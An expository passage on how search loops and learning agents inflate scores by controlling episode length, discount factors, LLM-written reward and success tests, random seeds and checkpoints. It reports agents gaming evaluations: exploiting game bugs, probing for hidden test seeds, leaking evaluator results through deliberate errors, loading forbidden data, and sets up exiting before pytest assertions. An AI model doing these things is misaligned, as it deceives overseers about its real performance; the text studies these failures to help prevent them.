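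The same choice affects shaping. Grześ requires zero potential at a step limit too, as do Müller and Kudenko. This is correct if the algorithm counts nothing after the limit. If the algorithm adds an estimate of future reward, the usual potential can stay, because shaping lowers the value of every state by its potential. The estimate therefore contains $-\Phi(s_N)$, which cancels the leftover term.

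An evaluator has to make a similar decision when comparing finished policies. With a limit of 1,000 steps, a walker that would fall at step 1,001 gets the same score as one that would never fall.

### Averages and short bursts

Dividing the total reward by the number of steps solves the problem of the sign, since adding a constant to every reward then raises every average by the same amount. But it creates a new incentive to stop early.

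Suppose the score is average speed and the episode ends when a robot falls. One robot walks at 2 metres per second for ten seconds and scores 2. Another lunges 3 metres in half a second, falls, and scores 6. Over a fixed ten seconds, the lunge would score 0.3, so 5.7 of its 6 points are condition gain, which here comes from ending the episode early.

More generally, if $v(T)$ is the speed at time $T$ and $\bar v(T)$ is the average so far, then

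$$\frac{d\bar v}{dT} = \frac{v(T)-\bar v(T)}{T}.$$

A candidate's average speed starts to fall as soon as its current speed drops below that average. A candidate that can't regain its early speed therefore scores best by ending the episode at that moment.

A fixed duration weakens this incentive but doesn't guarantee good behaviour. Karl Sims's falling creatures, from *Evolving Virtual Creatures* (1994), each had ten seconds, and according to Lehman and colleagues, some added somersaults to travel further. A creature that landed 5 metres away after two seconds would average 0.5 metres per second over the full ten, compared with 2.5 if it could end the episode on landing. Even the lower score could beat those of creatures that had barely learned to move.

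### A scoring trick repeated until the frame cap

A longer episode can also multiply the effect of a bug. Lehman and colleagues describe an agent that a team at the University of Freiburg evolved to play the Atari game Q\*bert, in which the player hops around a pyramid of cubes. The agent learned to lure an enemy into jumping off the pyramid with it. It earned points for killing the enemy, and because of a bug the game didn't deduct a life, so the agent could repeat the trick until the evaluation stopped the game at 100,000 frames.

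The agent also found a bug unknown to the game's original developers. When it completed the first level in a particular way, the cubes began to blink, the next level never started, and the agent gained points rapidly as it hopped around. The best known score rose from around 24,000 to nearly a million.

A lower frame cap would have limited the score without removing the exploit. If the agent scored at a steady rate over the full 100,000 frames, it would have passed 24,000 points after about 2,400. A cap low enough to prevent that would probably also have cut off most games played without the exploit.

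### Discount factors that the agent tunes

A discount factor sets a soft limit on an episode because it gives distant rewards little weight. As a rule of thumb, the horizon is $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, or 100 steps for $\gamma=0.99$ and 200 for $\gamma=0.995$. A short horizon often speeds up learning, especially early on, but one that is too short makes the agent ignore important later rewards.

In *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Xu, van Hasselt and Silver let the agent tune its own discount factor during training. The procedure repeats three steps:

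1. The agent updates its policy using returns calculated with its current discount factor, $\gamma$.
2. The algorithm measures the updated policy on new experience, using a fixed discount factor, $\gamma'$.
3. It adjusts $\gamma$ in the direction that would have improved this measurement.

The outer objective, used in step 2, needs its own discount factor because the agent could otherwise raise its score just by changing how the score is calculated. With a reward of +1 per step forever, the return is $1/(1-\gamma)$, so raising $\gamma$ from 0.99 to 0.999 would raise the score from 100 to 1,000 with no change in behaviour. With a reward of −1 per step, lowering $\gamma$ from 0.99 to zero would raise the score from −100 to −1. As with episode length, the sign of the per-step reward determines whether the agent gains from a longer or shorter horizon, although the horizon here is soft rather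 than hard.

Letting the agent choose $\gamma$, the discount factor used in training, improved its scores when $\gamma'$, the discount factor used to evaluate it, was fixed and the agent could not change it. On 57 Atari games that started from positions in human play, the median score rose from 144% to 233% of human level when $\gamma'$ was 0.99, and from 212% to 268% when it was 0.995.

Fixing $\gamma'$ in the formula does not fully ensure this separation, because the outer objective also needs an estimate of later rewards, which comes from a part of the agent called the critic. Bonnet, Midgley and Laterre (2022), in *Debiasing Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning by Learning the Outer Value Function*, noticed that existing methods used a critic trained with the agent's own $\gamma$, so the tuned discount factor still affected the evaluation.

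Suppose the agent can take 1 point now or wait 50 steps for 2 points. With $\gamma'=0.995$, the later reward is worth about 1.56, so waiting is better. But if the critic uses $\gamma=0.95$, the later reward is worth only about 0.16 in the outer objective, so taking the point now scores higher. The algorithm then lowers $\gamma$ further, which leads to even more short-sighted policies.

In a simple test that required long-term planning, agents with this flaw never raised their discount factor $\gamma$ and failed the task. They succeeded when Bonnet and colleagues added a second critic trained with $\gamma'$. In the game Snake, the flaw only slowed learning, and agents with and without the second critic eventually reached the maximum score. Bonnet and colleagues deliberately started $\gamma$ too low in both tests to make the effect visible, so it may be milder in ordinary use.

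### The length of a language model's answer

When researchers train a language model by reinforcement learning, an episode is usually one answer and each token is a step. The model ends the episode by producing a special end marker, so its own policy determines the episode's length, as Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*. Longer answers leave more room for reasoning and self-correction, but they use more compute and can accumulate errors.

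Nearly all such training uses a discount factor of 1 and gives a single reward at the end, so a correct answer earns the same at any length. To encourage shorter answers, some methods give zero reward to any answer over a token limit, and others subtract a penalty that grows with length. Yang and colleagues suggest that a discount factor slightly below 1 could also work, although few researchers have tried it. At $\gamma=0.999$, a correct answer of 200 tokens would be worth about 0.82 and one of 1,000 tokens about 0.37.

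A penalty per token can bring back termination bias. If a correct answer earns 1 point and each token subtracts 0.001, a correct answer of 1,500 tokens earns −0.5, while giving up immediately earns about zero. Discounting avoids this when wrong answers earn zero, because a correct answer keeps some positive value however long it is.

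## Reward functions written by language models

A language model that writes a reward function can sometimes change the rules of the task, because the same code may also decide when an episode ends or whether the task is done. A policy can't change those rules, though it can lengthen or shorten its own episodes.

A search over reward functions trains a policy on each one and then has to compare the policies. The points they earn are not comparable, because each reward function has its own scale. Suppose one candidate gives a walking robot 1 point per metre and another gives it 100 points per time step whatever it does. A search that compared totals would choose the second, which gives 100,000 points over 1,000 time steps, even though the robot learns nothing from it.

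This is why Ma and colleagues gave Eureka its separate fitness function, $F$. If $A(R)$ is the policy that the learning algorithm produces from reward function $R$, the search tries to maximise

$$F(A(R)).$$

Multiplying every reward by ten doesn't raise the fitness score unless it leads to a better policy. The language model receives the fitness scores, but it can't change how the fitness function $F$ calculates them.

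### Eureka step by step

1. GPT-4 receives a description of the task in words, plus the part of the simulator's code that defines what the robot observes.
2. It writes 16 reward functions.
3. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm, PPO, trains one policy on each function that runs, with the same settings for all of them.
4. The fitness function scores the policies.
5. The best reward function goes back to GPT-4 with a report on its training, which lists the fitness, the episode length and the value of each part of the reward at regular intervals.
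6. GPT-4 writes 16 new versions, and the search stops after five rounds.

Ma and colleagues ran this search five times per task, for a total of 400 reward functions. Each candidate got only one training run, so a function could win partly by luck. They therefore trained five new policies on the winning function and averaged their scores, using the best of ten saved versions from each run. The training settings had been tuned for the benchmark's human-written rewards, so if they favoured either kind of reward, it was probably the human-written kind.

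In 2023, Eureka used an early version of GPT-4 to write reward functions that beat those of human experts on 83% of 29 simulated robot tasks. The average improvement was 52%, after Ma and colleagues capped a few extreme scores. When GPT-4 received only the fitness scores, without the training report, the average result on nine of the tasks fell by 28.6%.

The separate fitness function also let the search accept rewards that a person might have rejected. One generated reward for opening a cabinet drawer had a correlation of −0.30 with the human-written reward, but produced a much better policy.

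### Who ends the episode in Eureka

A fixed fitness function offers little protection if the candidate controls the episodes that the function measures. In Eureka's pole-balancing task, fitness is how long the episode lasts. If a candidate's code could cancel the rule that ends the episode when the pole falls, it could give every policy the maximum score.

In the main experiments, the generated code returned only the reward and its components, so the simulator's own code still determined when episodes ended. But Ma and colleagues print a human-written function from the same benchmark, for a block-pushing task, that calculates the reward, the resets and the number of successes together. If GPT-4 had replaced that whole function, it would have written its own success test.

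In one side experiment, GPT-4 also wrote the rule for ending an episode. A person guided it towards a natural running style for a simulated humanoid, using written comments in place of the automatic report. The functions GPT-4 wrote returned a reset signal as well as a reward, and the signal ended the episode at the time limit or when the torso tilted by more than about 41 degrees. The functions received an input called `termination_height`, presumably from the simulator's original rule, but never used it. An episode could therefore continue while the robot crouched, as long as its torso stayed upright. After the second version, the person complained of a "duck walk" with a very low torso. A height limit might have prevented this, depending on where it was set.

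The looser rule couldn't inflate a score in this case because a person judged each gait by eye. But the person had to check the code as well as watch the robot. GPT-4 penalised a low torso in its third version of the code and dropped the penalty in its fourth, and the person asked for it back in their last comment.

### ARCHIE's success and failure tests

*Towards Autonomous Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Robotic Manipulation with Large Language Models* (Turcato, Iovino and colleagues, 2025) describes ARCHIE, a system for robot arms in which generated code always helps decide when an episode ends. The user states the conditions for success and failure in words, and GPT-4 writes the reward, a success test and a failure test. In one task, the robot succeeds if it pushes a blue cube to within 4 cm of a red one, and fails if its gripper strays more than 10 cm from the blue cube. The episode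 ends when either condition is met, or after 1,000 steps (ten simulated seconds).

GPT-4's rewards typically include small bonuses for progress, such as 1 point per step for each finger touching the cube. These invite survival bias, since a robot could earn more by holding the cube than by finishing. ARCHIE counters this with a fixed formula for the reward on success,

$$R_F = 10\,T\max(b,1),$$

where $T$ is the maximum number of steps and $b$ is the sum of the positive rewards at that moment. If two fingers earn 2 points per step, holding the cube for a whole episode earns 2,000 points. Succeeding while holding it earns an extra 20,000. As long as the bonuses were never higher earlier in the episode, the robot can't have collected more than a tenth of $R_F$ on the way.

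The formula removes the robot's reason to avoid finishing the task, but it still rewards delay. Without discounting, the robot in this example would earn 1,600 more points by succeeding at step 900 than at step 100. ARCHIE's discount factor of 0.99 makes earlier success worth more. Discounted to the start of the episode, success at step 100 is worth about 7,400 points and success at step 900 about 200.

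Turcato and colleagues tested the formula on three tasks in a simple two-dimensional simulation, with ten generated rewards per task and ten training runs per reward. Policies trained with the formula solved the tasks consistently, while those trained on rewards that GPT-4 designed freely were much less reliable. ARCHIE also reached high success rates on most of ten simulated robot tasks, while policies trained on simple distance-based rewards solved only a few.

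The only success tests Turcato and colleagues describe were written by GPT-4, so these success rates apparently depend on GPT-4's tests. Videos of a real robot performing some of the tasks provide a separate check, but they don't give a success rate.

An overly lenient success test would be especially harmful in ARCHIE, because the formula rewards passing it far more than anything else. The code printed in the paper contains a plainly wrong test. The user wanted the robot to lower a vial into a centrifuge while keeping both fingers on it. Because of a double negative, the test passes only if the vial is low enough and the failure test is also triggered, meaning a finger has lost contact or the vial has moved more than 4 cm sideways. The robot could therefore earn at least 10,000 points if it dropped the vial, but would never get the success reward if it followed the instructions.

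Two other tests look exploitable. In a task where one gripper hands a box to the other, the left gripper must stay off the box for 50 steps. The code never resets its count when the left gripper touches the box again, so non-consecutive steps would still count towards the 50. The test for picking up a cube checks only the cube's height, the only condition in the user's wording, so flicking the cube upwards might pass.

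The faults are in the printed code, but Turcato and colleagues don't mention them or report any policy exploiting them. ARCHIE also writes each reward only once, so no search selected for easy tests. If Eureka's loop compared 16 such packages, each by its own success test, the package with the easiest test would have an advantage unrelated to its reward, which would be a condition gain.

### Diagnosing rewards that fail

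*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) looks at what goes wrong when a language model writes the rewards but doesn't control the success test. Most of the tasks are small grid worlds. In DoorKey, for instance, an agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote extra rewards for steps along the way, and the environment recorded whether the agent reached the goal.

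Two kinds of failure were common. In the first, which Wang and colleagues call reward flooding, rewards given at every step outweigh the reward for finishing. One function gave 0.02 for each step forward, and the agent learned to walk in circles, succeeding only about 5% of the time. In the second, the code contained errors about the environment, such as mixing up the numbers for different actions. Rewards too small to guide the agent were less common.

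To address this, they trained briefly on each reward, applied a few fixed rules to the results, and asked the language model for a revision. If the average reward was above 0.5 but fewer than 20% of episodes succeeded, they added a warning about reward hacking to the prompt. The table shows average success rates on two tasks.

| Reward | DoorKey | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| No extra reward | 2.3% | 11.7% |
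| Written once | 58.3% | 31.2% |
| Revised using scores only | 68.6% | 11.5% |
| Revised using scores and a list of common mistakes | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| Revised using scores, the list and specific warnings | 97.6% | 86.7% |

The general list of mistakes accounts for much of the gain. The specific warnings may add something, but the differences between the last two rows are within the noise of ten runs. A stricter comparison used the same detailed instructions for the first draft and the revision, with three language models on both tasks. The six changes in success rate ranged from −5.6 to +15.7 percentage points, and none was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

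Wang and colleagues also compared diagnosis with a small search, limiting both to four calls to Haiku and 4,500 training episodes. The search tested two rewards written by Haiku, then two revisions of the better one, and kept the best of the four. It succeeded in 98.4% of DoorKey episodes, against 94.6% for diagnosis, and in 61.7% of KeyCorridor episodes, against 46.5%. With ten paired runs per task, either difference could be chance ($p = 0.15$ and $p = 0.34$). These results do not show an advantage for diagnosis over plain selection, although a search with four candidates is weak evidence about one with Eureka's 400.

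The warnings depend on a meaningful success test. Two simulated running tasks had no definition of success, so the software recorded every episode as a failure. With rewards around 2,000 and no recorded successes, the rule triggered a reward-hacking warning in every round, which led Haiku to remove useful parts of the reward. Wang and colleagues replaced the rule with one that tracked whether returns were rising. This stopped the false alarms but did not reliably improve results. On one of the tasks, a one-legged hopper, using the whole episode budget to train with the default reward gave a return of 882, compared with 525 for the original diagnostic method.

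### Models that write more of the test

Other systems let the language model control different parts of the evaluation. In RoboGen, as Turcato and colleagues describe it, a model proposes a task, writes a reward for it and builds a simulated scene from a library of available objects. The model does not control the library or the learning algorithms. A high success rate on these tasks is hard to interpret, because the model could have proposed easy ones.

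DrEureka extends Eureka to walking robots in the real world. The language model also sets the ranges within which training randomly varies physical properties such as friction, so that the policy can cope with conditions outside the simulator. Narrow ranges make the simulated task easier, so a simulated score under the model's own ranges could be misleading. A trial on the physical robot avoids this problem because the model can't set the friction of a real floor.

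*Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (Cardenoso and Caarls, 2025) describes LEARN-Opt, which does not need a human-written fitness function. Language models receive a description of the system and the goal, and write reward functions. A training program runs these functions, and the models then devise metrics and rank the results by them. Cardenoso and Caarls report policies comparable to or better than Eureka's, but they also found that the average candidate fails, so the whole process needs several runs.

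If every candidate in a batch is scored on the same metrics, none of them sets its own test, and a badly chosen metric is an error in $V$ rather than a condition gain. Comparisons between runs are riskier because, if each run generates its own metrics, a high score may only reflect an easy metric. Choosing among runs therefore requires a common measure.

### What a fixed fitness function leaves open

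Keeping the fitness function separate prevents a reward function from being used to evaluate itself, but the fitness function can still measure the wrong thing. Eureka's fitness function for the humanoid measured forward speed. Ma and colleagues showed 20 people videos of the fastest runner from the automatic search and of one trained with human comments. A large majority preferred the one trained with human comments, which was slower but steadier.

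Human-written tests can also contain plain mistakes. Eureka's appendix lists the fitness functions and task descriptions for four door tasks from an existing benchmark. The two "open" tasks are described as closing a door, and the two "close" tasks as opening one. The fitness functions for the two "open" tasks also conflict, since one counts a handle distance above 0.5 as success and the other a distance below 0.5. Some of this may be misprints. If not, at least one fitness function rewards the opposite of its task's name or description.

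Ma and colleagues acknowledge that Eureka needs to be given the function, and that goals such as a stable gait are hard to express as a formula. They suggest that a model that can watch videos might replace the human who comments on the behaviour. That would save work, but someone would still have to check the model's judgement.

For tasks like ARCHIE's, a compromise that takes less work is to let the language model draft the success test, then check and freeze it before training starts. A few staged examples would catch gross errors. With the centrifuge, one recording of a vial lowered correctly and one of a vial dropped would have exposed the double negative.

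## Random seeds

Even a frozen success test can give a different result on every random seed, so a candidate that chooses its own seed can raise its score without improving in any other way. How long the gain lasts depends on what the seed controls:

- A training seed sets a network's starting weights and the order of its training data.
- A test seed generates the test cases, such as a simulated robot's starting poses or the jobs in a scheduling problem.
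- A built-in seed is a number in a finished program that makes random choices as it runs, for instance to break ties.

Anyone who reuses a training recipe will normally train with a new seed, and a deployed robot will start from new poses. A seed built into a program stays the same, but its effect changes with the input. If seed 7 happens to break ties well on ten test problems, there is no reason to expect it to do so on an eleventh. A lucky seed is harmless only if the user needs nothing beyond the result it produced, such as a circle packing that anyone can check.

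### The best of k seeds

Suppose a recipe's score varies between seeds according to a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. A search tries $k$ seeds and keeps the best. The best score is less than $z$ standard deviations above the mean only if all $k$ scores are, which has probability $\Phi(z)^k$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability for a single score. The expected best score is therefore

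$$\mathbb{E}[\max] = \mu + c_k\sigma, \qquad c_k = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\,k\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{k-1}\,dz,$$

where $\varphi$ is the height of the normal curve. The factor $c_k$ is about 1.54 for 10 seeds, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. It grows slowly because it can't exceed $\sqrt{2\ln k}$.

If a recipe has an average accuracy of 94.0% and a spread of 0.2 points across seeds, its best of 10 seeds scores about 94.3%, its best of 100 about 94.5%, and its best of 1,000 about 94.65%. A better recipe that averages 94.3% and runs once would lose to the best of those 100 seeds by about 0.2 points on average. On a new seed, the first recipe's expected accuracy is 94.0% again, because the new draw is independent of the earlier ones. The entire half point gained by trying 100 seeds was therefore condition gain, though repeats on the chosen seed would give 94.5% every time.

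The formula also shows that keeping the best result favours candidates whose results vary more. *The Implementation Lottery* (Ning, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) points out that if two candidates have the same average, the one with the larger spread has the higher expected maximum.

### Lucky networks and lucky recipes

*torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (Picard, 2021) measures how much the seed alone can change a score. Picard trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of labelled photographs, with 10,000 seeds, for 30 seconds each. Accuracy averaged 90.02%, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points, and ranged from 89.01% to 90.83%. The formula predicts that the best of 10,000 draws will be 3.85 standard deviations above the mean, or about 90.9%, which is close to the observed maximum. Computer vision researchers at the time would have considered the 1.82-point gap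 between the best and worst seeds a significant improvement.

Picard also ran 500 seeds for a minute each. The average rose to 90.70%, but the standard deviation was still 0.20. Picard concluded that some seeds are intrinsically better than others.

Jordan (2023) tested this idea in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* by training 60,000 networks at each of four training lengths and splitting the CIFAR-10 test photographs into two halves. A network that is really better should do well on both halves. After 64 passes through the training data, the top quarter of networks on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second. The best network on the first half was not above average on the second.

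Jordan attributes the variation to the networks making nearly independent mistakes, as if each network tossed a biased coin for every photograph. Coin tosses alone would give a standard deviation of 0.145 points on the full test set, and the measured value was 0.149. Jordan estimates that the standard deviation would be about 0.03 points on an unlimited supply of new photographs.

Networks trained for only four passes showed real differences in quality. Their standard deviation was 0.56 points, but coin tosses could explain only 0.22, and networks that did well on one half tended to do well on the other. Jordan also found such differences when fine-tuning the language model BERT-Large, an unstable process, and when the test data differed in kind from the training data.

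Search loops rely on short training runs, so a lucky seed may produce a network worth keeping. The seed doesn't make the recipe better for someone who uses it to train another network.

### Seed 137

Karpathy's autoresearch loop runs each version of a training script for five minutes and lets the agent edit the file that contains the random seed. In the plot Karpathy published with the project, the last improvement the agent kept was changing the seed from 42 to 137. Hernandez (2026), in *vibe research*, cited this change as a sign that such systems are still closer to automated hyperparameter search than to autonomous science. Seed 137 did not help in a later overnight session, and Karpathy called such findings fragile. That is expected, because the same seed amounts to a new random draw once the rest of the training recipe changes.

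Forbidding the agent to change the seed would not fully solve the problem, because other edits can change the random numbers too. Thomas describes an example in *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32i*, from training a language model with 163 million parameters. Running the same code with the same seed on another machine more than a month later produced identical weights. But adding bias terms to the attention layers changed the starting weights, even with the same seed, because the program then used its random numbers in a different order.

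Changing only the seed in Thomas's original code lowered the test loss by 0.018 in one run and 0.038 in another. The bias terms had lowered it by 0.023, and gradient clipping, a common way to limit sudden large updates, by 0.014. An agent that makes 100 useless edits in a night may therefore have effectively tried almost 100 seeds, and the best version will look about 2.5 standard deviations better than average. Picard suspected that human researchers do the same thing without realising it when they adjust a model by trial and error.

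### AlphaEvolve and the Gemini probes

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) saw AlphaEvolve select for this kind of luck. They used it to design probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations. AlphaEvolve tested about 2,500 designs. The best validation error fell sharply early in the search, which Kramár and colleagues attribute to "climbing randomness". The final designs improved less on separate test data than the validation results had suggested. The search still closed about half of the gap in test error between the starting design and the best possible probe.

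To fix this, they had the evaluator train each design on several seeds. To decide whether extra seeds were worth the computing time, they simulated a simplified search in which each program had a random true improvement and a random measurement error.

A rough calculation shows the trade-off. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.1 points for the designs' true merits and 0.2 points for the seed noise, and there is enough computing time for 1,600 training runs. Averaging over $n$ seeds divides the variance of the noise by $n$, so merit makes up $0.1^2/(0.1^2+0.2^2/n)$ of the winner's lead. The table shows the expected lead over the average design, in points, if the designs are independent.

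| Designs | Seeds per design | Measured lead | Real lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| 400 | 4 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| 100 | 16 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| 25 | 64 | 0.20 | 0.19 |

Testing each design with only one seed produces the winner with the highest measured score but the worst actual performance. Past a certain point, though, extra seeds take time that would be better spent testing more designs.

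Kramár and colleagues also selected seeds, training each type of probe with 100 different seeds and keeping the version with the lowest validation loss. Compared with the median seed, this lowered the test loss by 0.008 on average, though the median reduction was only 0.003. Architecture mattered much more. On median seeds, the best architecture had a test loss of 0.025, compared with 0.064 for a simple linear probe.

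Choosing a seed was reasonable here because the product is the trained probe, which nobody has to train again. The test data was also of a different kind from the training data, which is one of the cases where Jordan found real differences between seeds.

### Searching for the test seed

If test cases are secret, their seed must be secret too, because anyone with the seed and the generating code can recreate the cases. *AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) describes a program search in which LLM agents run their own experiments between official evaluations. The tasks included writing a rule for packing items into bins as they arrive and scheduling jobs in a workshop. The agents knew the distribution of the test cases but could not see the cases.

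In principle, an agent could generate a test set from each of many seeds, run a known program on it, and look for a seed that reproduces the program's official score. A match would probably reveal every hidden case, and the agent could then write a program tailored to those cases.

Peng and colleagues audited all 90 runs on the two tasks. Three of the agents' experiments tried to reconstruct hidden cases from the official scores, either by scanning seeds or by working backwards from a reference scheduling rule, and all three failed. One agent claimed to have found the seed for the packing task, but only 1.1% of the item sizes in its sequences matched the hidden ones. The sizes were whole numbers from 20 to 100, so random guessing would match about 1.2%.

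Agents did get other information out of the evaluator. In two packing runs without the experiment tool, agents wrote programs designed to fail so that their error messages would return results. One program compared about 150 packing rules on test cases it had generated, then reported the ranking in its error message. Neither program obtained any hidden cases.

A separate set of runs, on finding equations that fit data, had a more serious leak. An error message showed where the evaluator was stored, and later candidates used this to load training data they weren't supposed to access. Peng and colleagues then restricted the error messages and repeated the affected group of runs. They acknowledge that their audit could examine only the recorded code, outputs and reasoning, and that enforcing the limits would require a sandbox.

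Three failed attempts are weak evidence that a test seed is safe from guessing. Designers often pick small, familiar numbers such as 42, and an agent can check thousands of these if each test is fast. Drawing the test seed at random from a very large range takes no extra effort and makes such a search infeasible.

### Fixed or fresh seeds

A search loop can test every candidate on the same seeds or draw new ones each time. Fixed seeds make results repeatable and give all candidates the same test cases. But the search can overfit to them, and a single seed may be unrepresentative from the start. *We need to talk about random seeds* (Bethard, 2022) lists using one fixed seed for replicability as a risky practice. More than half of the 85 language-processing papers Bethard reviewed used seeds in this or another risky way.

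Overfitting to fixed seeds can be mild if there are enough of them. Peng and colleagues scored scheduling programs on five scenarios with ten seeds each, and later tested the final programs on ten new seeds per scenario. The score was the average delay relative to the reference rule, so lower was better. The average score was worse on the new seeds for eight of the nine combinations of search method and language model, but the average increase across all nine was only 0.013. Some of that increase may be because the new cases were harder. AgenticEvolve's lead over the other two methods on the new seeds was much larger, at 0.08 to 0.16.

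Fresh seeds give each candidate an unbiased score, but the loop can still keep a candidate because it got a lucky score. Suppose the current leader has a true average of 94.0% and once scored 94.5%. A new candidate with a true average of 94.3% and a standard deviation of 0.2 points across seeds has only a 16% chance of beating that score in one run. If the loop first re-tests the leader on 16 new seeds and compares against that average instead, the new candidate's chance rises to about 93%.

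Pairing combines some of the advantages of both methods. The loop draws new seeds for each round but gives every candidate in the round the same ones. If two candidates' scores have a correlation of $\rho$ across seeds, the variance of the difference between them is

$$\mathrm{Var}(A-B) = 2\sigma^2(1-\rho).$$

With a correlation of 0.9, pairing needs a tenth as many runs as independent seeds for the same precision. This works well for test seeds, because a hard set of jobs is hard for every scheduling rule, but less well for training seeds. According to Jordan, Summers and Dinneen found that changing a single bit of a network's starting weights produced as much variation in its predictions as a new run. The random variation in two recipes that share a training seed may therefore be almost uncorrelated by the end of training.

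### Re-testing leaders and measuring noise

Seed noise also determines how small a gain a test can detect. If two recipes each run on $n$ seeds, the difference between their averages has a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. If $\sigma$ is 0.2 points and each recipe runs once, a threshold of two standard deviations is 0.57 points. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 points would take 32 seeds per recipe.

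Two standard deviations is too low a threshold for picking winners from a large search. If an agent tries 1,000 useless changes, about 23 will score more than two standard deviations above average by luck. It is safer to pick the leaders first and then apply the threshold to new runs on fresh seeds.

Jain and Linares (2026), in *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy*, use this approach. In their system, Claude Sonnet 4.5 adjusts the training of neural networks that steer a simulated spacecraft. The procedure has three steps:

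1. Run a fixed baseline on ten seeds to measure the noise.
2. After the search, re-run the leading candidates on ten fresh seeds.
3. Accept a candidate if its new average beats the baseline's by at least two standard deviations and every run meets the safety rules.

When Jain and Linares re-tested configurations on fresh seeds, the winner changed on both of their tasks. In the docking task, where the spacecraft had to reach a target without entering a forbidden zone, the best single run scored 0.33 (lower is better). The same configuration averaged 0.61 on fresh seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.24. A wider network averaged 0.38, with a standard deviation of 0.07, so they chose it.

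The noise threshold shows only that a candidate is better than the baseline, which can be easy to achieve. In the other task, meeting a target in orbit, the baseline missed by 4.04 metres on average, with a standard deviation of 0.26 metres. Any candidate that missed by less than about 3.5 metres would have passed. The agent's best candidates missed by about 0.1 metres, so choosing between them depended on the comparison on fresh seeds rather than the threshold.

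The noise measurement is itself uncertain. For normally distributed scores, an estimate of the standard deviation has a typical error of about 50% with three seeds and 24% with ten. In the docking task, the learning rate seemed to matter when Jain and Linares compared its effect with an early noise estimate from a small sample, but not when they remeasured the noise with ten seeds.

Thomas's attempt to find the source of noise in language-model training has the same weakness. The standard deviation was 0.012 when only the starting weights varied and 0.009 when only the randomness during training varied, and Thomas concluded that the starting weights matter more. But each group had only three runs, so a difference at least that large in that direction would occur about a third of the time even if both sources mattered equally.

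### New seeds and new programs

Re-running a program on fresh seeds tests that program, but a search may also be meant to test the idea behind it. In a study with 3,048 attempts on 31 classification tasks, Ning and colleagues had language models write many separate programs for the same idea, such as a particular way of filtering the input data. Depending on the group, 69% to 83% of the programs that ran successfully had exactly the same accuracy on all three training seeds, so checking seeds would have suggested almost no noise. Yet accuracy varied between different programs for the same idea, with a standard deviation of about one percentage point.

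Ning and colleagues compared ways of choosing between ideas on 18 tasks, such as by one program's score or by the average of five, and found no significant differences in their main tests. In a preplanned secondary comparison, they picked the idea whose five programs had the best average score, then took the best of those programs. They tested it on new data alongside fresh programs for the same idea, under two ways of running the language model. The selected programs beat the baseline by 0.48 and 0.80 points, while the fresh ones beat it by 0.10 and 0.35. Implementing the idea again instead of reusing the selected code would therefore have lost more than half of the gain. However, a few tasks account for most of the difference between selected and fresh programs, which was only 0.02 to 0.03 points on the median task.

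If the goal is to judge an idea, the budget has to cover both new programs and new seeds. Suppose a new program costs $c_M$ and a training run costs $c_R$, and that programs and seeds contribute standard deviations of $\sigma_M$ and $\sigma_R$. The most efficient number of seeds per program is then

$$K^* = \frac{\sigma_R}{\sigma_M}\sqrt{\frac{c_M}{c_R}}.$$

For Ning and colleagues' tasks, one seed per program was best unless writing a program cost at least 9.5 to 13 times as much as a training run. Their programs mostly used gradient-boosted decision trees, whose accuracy hardly changed with the seed. Neural networks trained for a few minutes would probably need more seeds per program.

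## Stopping points

A score also depends on when measurement stops. Scores rise and fall during training and from one test run to the next, so a well-timed stop can make a candidate look better than it is. A candidate can influence which version of a trained model is scored, when its test ends, and when a search is judged to have enough evidence to report a winner.

### The best of ten checkpoints

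A model's last version isn't always its best, so researchers save copies, called checkpoints, during training. In Eureka's final comparisons, Ma and colleagues ran training five times with each reward function and scored each run by the best of ten checkpoints saved at fixed intervals. Every method got ten checkpoints, so none had extra chances at a high score.

Choosing the best checkpoint favours whichever reward function makes training more erratic, even when every method gets the same number of checkpoints. Suppose two reward functions both produce checkpoints that average 50 points, with independent, normally distributed variation around that average. If the standard deviation is 2 points for the first and 6 for the second, taking the best of ten raises the expected score to about 53 for the first and 59 for the second. Averaging over five runs doesn't remove the difference, because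 the expected gain is the same in every run with a given reward function.

Checkpoints from the same run are rarely independent, because a policy that is doing well will usually still be doing well a little later. Suppose any two checkpoints in a run have a correlation of $\rho$. Whatever they have in common can't help one beat another, so only the remaining variation counts, and the expected bonus is

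$$1.54\,\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}.$$

At $\rho=0.75$ the bonuses are half as large, about 1.5 and 4.6 points. This formula simplifies real training, where neighbouring checkpoints are more alike than distant ones and early checkpoints are usually worse, so fewer than ten have a realistic chance of being the best.

Part of the bonus can come from real differences in quality, because a user can keep a saved policy that is better than the others. The part that comes from lucky test episodes disappears on a new test. If quality and luck each account for half of the variance in the example with independent checkpoints, the second reward function's best checkpoint would score about 54.6 on new episodes instead of 59.

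The remedy is to choose the checkpoint on one set of episodes and score it on another. Scoring the last checkpoint would also remove the bonus, but it would penalise a reward function whose policies peaked early, even if the user could have saved them at that point.

### Exiting before the tests

A program can also end its own test. When a program finishes, it gives the operating system a number called an exit code, and zero means success. Many evaluators of Python code use this number, together with a standard testing tool called pytest:

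1. The evaluator starts pytest, which loads the candidate's code into its own process.
2. Pytest calls the candidate's function on a test input.
3. A line called an assertion compares the result with the correct answer.
4. After the last test, pytest exits with code zero if every assertion held, and with another number if any failed.
5. The evaluator reads the exit code and records a pass or a fail.

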